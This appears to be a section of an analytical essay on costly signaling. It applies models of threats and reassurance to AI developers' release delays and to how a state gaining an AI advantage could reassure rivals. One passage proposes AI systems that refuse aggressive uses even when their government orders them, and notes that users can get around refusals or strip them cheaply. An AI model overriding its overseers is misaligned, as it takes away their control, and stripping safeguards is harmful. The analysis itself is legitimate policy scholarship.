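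Days after the revision, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that no American company had received before. Anthropic was penalized for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and could presumably have avoided the penalty by giving way. The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic cared about those two limits, but little evidence of whether it would pause training. The two events seem contradictory only if commitment to safety is treated as a single hidden characteristic.

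On April 7 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defenses first. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company was not carrying out an earlier pledge.

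Anthropic gave up revenue from general sales each week it chose to wait. The amount could have been large. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a few months to earn back much of a model's cost before competition reduces their margins. Ball was discussing government limits on access, but a voluntary delay also shortens that period. Unlike the earlier delay of Claude, this one was public from the start.

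Some doubted that Anthropic was making a sacrifice. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that the company's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that it put Mythos on sale two months later with some added guardrails. An analysis on Fudan University's website calls Anthropic's public stance a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reports the view that the company's warnings were "pure hype". Anthropic replied that the limited release gave software makers time to fix flaws, and that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of the most serious kind. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

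Those figures are good evidence that the danger was real, but they do not resolve the objection about cost. In an invented example, delaying a model's release costs any company 10 in revenue and earns it a reputation for caution worth 6. A sincere company also values the harm it prevents at 5, so it gains 11 by waiting and delays the release. An insincere company gains only 6, so it releases the model. If publicity raises the value of the reputation to 12, both companies wait, and the delay no longer shows which one is sincere.

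The rise in Anthropic's valuation does not by itself show that withholding the model offset the cost of the delay. Investors may have been responding to the model's abilities, in which case a normal release would have pleased them just as much and the delay still had its full cost. The sceptics have a stronger case if withholding the model convinced investors that it was exceptional.

Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on June 9, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares on the stock market. The company said new guardrails made the release safe. By the next day it had walked back a policy that covertly limited the model's use for AI research. Even if Anthropic meant the restriction as a precaution, hiding it gave outsiders a reason to wonder what else its public documents left out. As with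 OpenAI in 2023, conduct the company had not meant as a signal could weaken the message of a careful system card.

A company can also hold back earlier, by delaying the training of its next model. It would then be unable to use its computing capacity as planned and would receive revenue later. These costs would accumulate only while the company waited, so most of them would again come from the restraint itself. Publicly naming a start date would add a small tied-hands cost, because the company would be embarrassed if anyone found out it had started earlier.

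Such a delay could cost a company a great deal and still do little for safety, for instance if its competitors carried on training. If the company continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, both the cost and the benefit would probably be lower.

Outsiders would also find a delayed training run harder to check than a delayed release. Customers can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a company has begun training one. Compute accounting of the kind that Imbrie and colleagues proposed for military AI could help if it showed what the company was using its chips for.

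## Whether a theory of threats also works for promises of restraint

Fearon and Quek mainly modeled states that want others to believe they will fight. Most of the AI signals in *Decoding Intentions* are instead meant to show that the sender is careful or harmless. The four types of cost work for both purposes only if the costs that deter false threats also deter false promises of restraint.

### Why peaceful aims are harder to prove

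Scholars use *reassurance* to mean signaling that one's aims do not threaten the receiver. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, contrasts it with signaling resolve in order to win concessions. A bluffing state exaggerates how far its aims conflict with the receiver's, while a state planning aggression hides the conflict. Yoder gives three reasons why reassurance is usually harder than signaling resolve.

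One difference between promises of restraint and threats is how growing power affects their credibility. A weak but rising state has to behave well, even if it has hostile aims, because stronger states could still hold back its growth. Observers therefore cannot tell whether it will continue once it is strong. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have done so to avoid containment. Growing power makes threats more credible, since a state that is willing to fight while weak will be more willing when it is strong.

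Reassurance also differs from threats because it is often costly even for honest senders. A resolved state loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it means to carry the threat out. But a peaceful state that cuts its army, or buys only defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient, becomes more vulnerable to third parties. Honest states may therefore send only signals weak enough for aggressive states to copy.

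Audience costs also lend less credibility to assurances than to threats, because voters who dislike a rival have little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which assurances produced weaker audience costs than threats did, or none. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment on international reputation in which Takei found that audience costs can make assurances credible.

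Yoder's claim about costly reassurance is based on the signals that scholars have proposed rather than a count of the signals that states have sent, so it could partly reflect what scholars have chosen to study.

The third reason is that receivers often cannot tell which issue motivates a sender. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources and national identity, which matter little to the United States, or about military power and trade routes, which matter a great deal. A hostile state will name the motive that worries the receiver least, as Nazi Germany did when it said it was expanding to reunite ethnic Germans. A state bargaining over a known dispute gains more by being honest about its priorities, because it wants concessions on the issues it values most.

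Good conduct can be just as ambiguous. Patell and Guest note that spending on research to make AI models follow their developers' written rules may be weak evidence of restraint, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

Yoder suggests that the receiver can make reassurance easier. A declining power could impose some containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. The declining power could also withdraw from a region, which would give a hostile state less reason to hide its aims. Withdrawing would help reveal the rising state's aims, but it would hurt the declining power if they turned out to be hostile.

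### A game about overwhelming power

The problem of changing power is most extreme in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI were about to give it a *decisive strategic advantage*. They define this as a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, but a rival that feared one might start a war to prevent it.

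They adapt Fearon's game to this situation. The sender learns whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal of size *m*. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c* and end the game. If the rival stays peaceful, the sender acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival. Using it is worth *V_D* to an aggressive sender and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival *V_B*, which is more than *c*.

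The table gives an aggressive sender's payoffs. A restrained sender's payoffs are the same except that *V_D* is zero.

| Outcome | Sunk cost | Installment cost | Tied hands | Reducible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival starts a war | −*c* − *m* | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* − *m* |
| Sender uses its advantage | *V_D* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* |
| Sender refrains | −*m* | −*m* | 0 | 0 |

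Suppose, using invented figures, that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that aggression would gain an aggressive sender 50 and make the rival lose 100. The rival will attack unless it receives a convincing signal of restraint. A restrained sender would give up at most 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive sender would give up to 60, because the rival's trust saves it 10 and lets it take another 50.

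In Fearon's game, the resolved state values the prize most, so it can bear a higher cost than a bluffer. When the message is a promise of restraint, the aggressor has the most to gain from being believed, so any sunk cost high enough to deter it would also deter the restrained state. Installment costs fail to screen out the aggressor for the same reason.

This result depends on both types losing the same amount in a war. If a restrained state expected to lose 70 and an aggressive one only 10, a sunk cost of 65 would separate them. But for a sunk cost to separate them, the difference in their war losses has to exceed the whole gain from aggression, which is unlikely if the gain is lasting dominance.

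Tied hands can work because the sender incurs the penalty only if it uses its advantage. If an aggressive sender gains 50 from aggression and 0 from restraint, a penalty of 60 reduces its payoff from aggression to −10, so it refrains. With a penalty of 40, aggression still yields 10, so the sender waits for its advantage and then uses it. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from aggression.

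A reducible cost has the same threshold, because the sender recovers it by refraining. But if the rival attacks anyway, a sender that paid 60 in advance loses a total of 70, compared with 10 under tied hands. In one respect, reducible costs suit promises better than threats, because a government that promises restraint recovers its payment when the promise succeeds. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers their cost only if its threat fails and war comes.

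Real examples are harder to find, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that there is little precedent for using reducible costs to show restraint.

When tied hands or reducible costs keep the peace in this game, they do so through a pooling equilibrium. The rival learns nothing about the sender's intentions, but stays peaceful because even an aggressive sender would now refrain. These measures are closer to Schelling's idea of binding oneself than to Spence's idea of revealing a hidden characteristic.

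Patell and Guest find one case in which tied hands distinguish aggressive states from others. An aggressive state may fear that if it doesn't use its advantage, its rival will catch up. If it considers this at least as bad as war, it will refuse a tied cost of 60. The refusal reveals that it is aggressive, but the rival then attacks, starting the war that the signal was meant to prevent.

It may also be hard to create a large enough tied cost. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries might no longer be able to punish a dominant state. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem, because a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a state with overwhelming power.

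### If a restrained state changes

Patell and Guest's *type shift* problem is that a restrained sender may not stay restrained. Governments change, and the prospect of dominance may change the people who remain in office. The standard models treat a sender's type as fixed, but Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained sender turns aggressive with probability *p* before it acquires its advantage. The rival then expects to lose *p* × *V_B* if it stays peaceful and *c* if it starts a preventive war, so it stays peaceful only if *p* is at most *c*/*V_B*. With the invented figures, this threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent.

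Patell and Guest say this can make the tied-hands equilibrium break down. But that equilibrium exists only if the tied cost is large enough to restrain an aggressive sender. With a tied cost of 60, a state that turns aggressive would still get −10 from aggression, so it refrains, and the rival has no reason to attack even if *p* is 100 percent.

The condition matters when the tied cost is too small, such as 40. The rival must then also consider that the sender may have been aggressive from the start. If the rival puts that chance at 5 percent, and the chance of a restrained sender turning aggressive at 6 percent, the total risk is 10.7 percent. The rival attacks at that level, though it would not have attacked over either risk alone.

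Even a large penalty for breaking a promise of restraint can fail if the sender comes to want dominance more. If new leaders value dominance at 80 instead of 50, they still gain 20 after a penalty of 60. A safe penalty has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive leaders the rival thinks could plausibly take office, which makes it harder for today's leaders to accept.

### Rivals that are unsure

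The 10 percent threshold can also make reassurance easier. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will acquire one, and whether it would use it aggressively. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 40, 50 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The overall risk is 12 percent, which is above the threshold, so the rival attacks. If modest signals lower the last figure to 45 percent, the overall risk falls to 9 percent and the rival stays peaceful, even though it still thinks American aggression is quite likely if the opportunity arises. The promise of restraint also may not have to last forever, since the rival might expect to catch up.

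Measures that could not restrain a determined aggressor may therefore still be useful. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, writing that principle into the rules for AI models, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An automated strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Reassurance can also backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons programs could lead others to think the weapons are nearly finished.

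### Making aggression costly or impossible

Patell and Guest consider more drastic measures for rivals that expect the worst. One is *escrow*, in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Greek city-states exchanged hostages for a similar purpose. Escrow is a reducible cost that a state could in principle make as large as necessary. But if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait to get them back and then attack.

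Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. American users could work with them remotely, so the deposit could stay in place indefinitely. It would still have to be worth as much as the gain from aggression. An aggressive state might also try to take it back by force, though the host could make that harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack.

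A *foreclosure guarantee* would instead make aggression very difficult or impossible. Developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to use them even when the government orders it. If this worked, the guarantee would hold even if the potential gain from aggression grew or the government became more aggressive. But users can often get around a model's refusals, and anyone with access to its parameters can remove them cheaply. A model that looks harmless might also contribute to research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

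Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and *automatic degradation*, which would damage or lock a state's own assets if it struck first. For instance, a switch might cut power to the state's military data centers. The closest precedent they give is the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

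The measures need different kinds of verification:

| Measure | What others must be able to check |
|---|---|
| Escrow | Whether the sender has broken its promise, in time to seize or destroy the assets |
| Limits on AI systems | What the known systems can and will do, and whether secret ones exist |
| Active shields | Whether the limits are genuine and cover enough of the arsenal, and whether the sender is building unrestricted replacements |
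| Automatic degradation | Whether the trigger responds to real attacks and resists false signals |

Proving that no secret AI systems exist may be the hardest task. It could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, a more intrusive version of the compute accounting in *Decoding Intentions*. Inspectors would also need to learn enough about the known systems to judge them without learning how to build them.

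The game assumes that the rival observes the signal perfectly. Dropping that assumption shows how reliable verification has to be. With the invented figures, a rival that is certain the sender is aggressive will stay peaceful only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the restraint will hold. If it thinks the sender has a one-in-three chance of being aggressive, 70 percent confidence is enough. Imperfect inspections could therefore keep the peace if the rival already has some trust in the sender, but might fail if it has none.

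Inspections can also make matters worse. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, warns that a country might become more worried after learning about an adversary's AI development. Delaney also wants to investigate whether AI could greatly improve lie detection. Better lie detection could reveal what leaders intend now, but not what their successors will want.

### AI as a signal of resolve

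Governments can also use AI to make threats. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that autonomous weapons make a strong state's threats against a weak opponent more credible, because the state risks little by carrying them out. Against an opponent that can do serious damage in return, sending machines shows little willingness to suffer, so putting soldiers at risk remains a stronger signal. Automation can also tie a leader's hands by removing the choice to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened with missiles or aircraft. Participants rated the chance of a strike about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would launch it than when Vladimir Putin would decide. Among 117 members of Parliament, automation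 made no significant difference to the threat's credibility, although it made them slightly less willing to defy the threat. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Russia's orders and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government might lack that confirmation, which would make it easier for a state to bluff about automating a launch. The British public also thought an accidental launch more likely with automation. If automation makes nuclear threats more effective, a state that promises to keep humans in control gives up some power to coerce others. That would make the promise a more informative signal of restraint if others could verify it.
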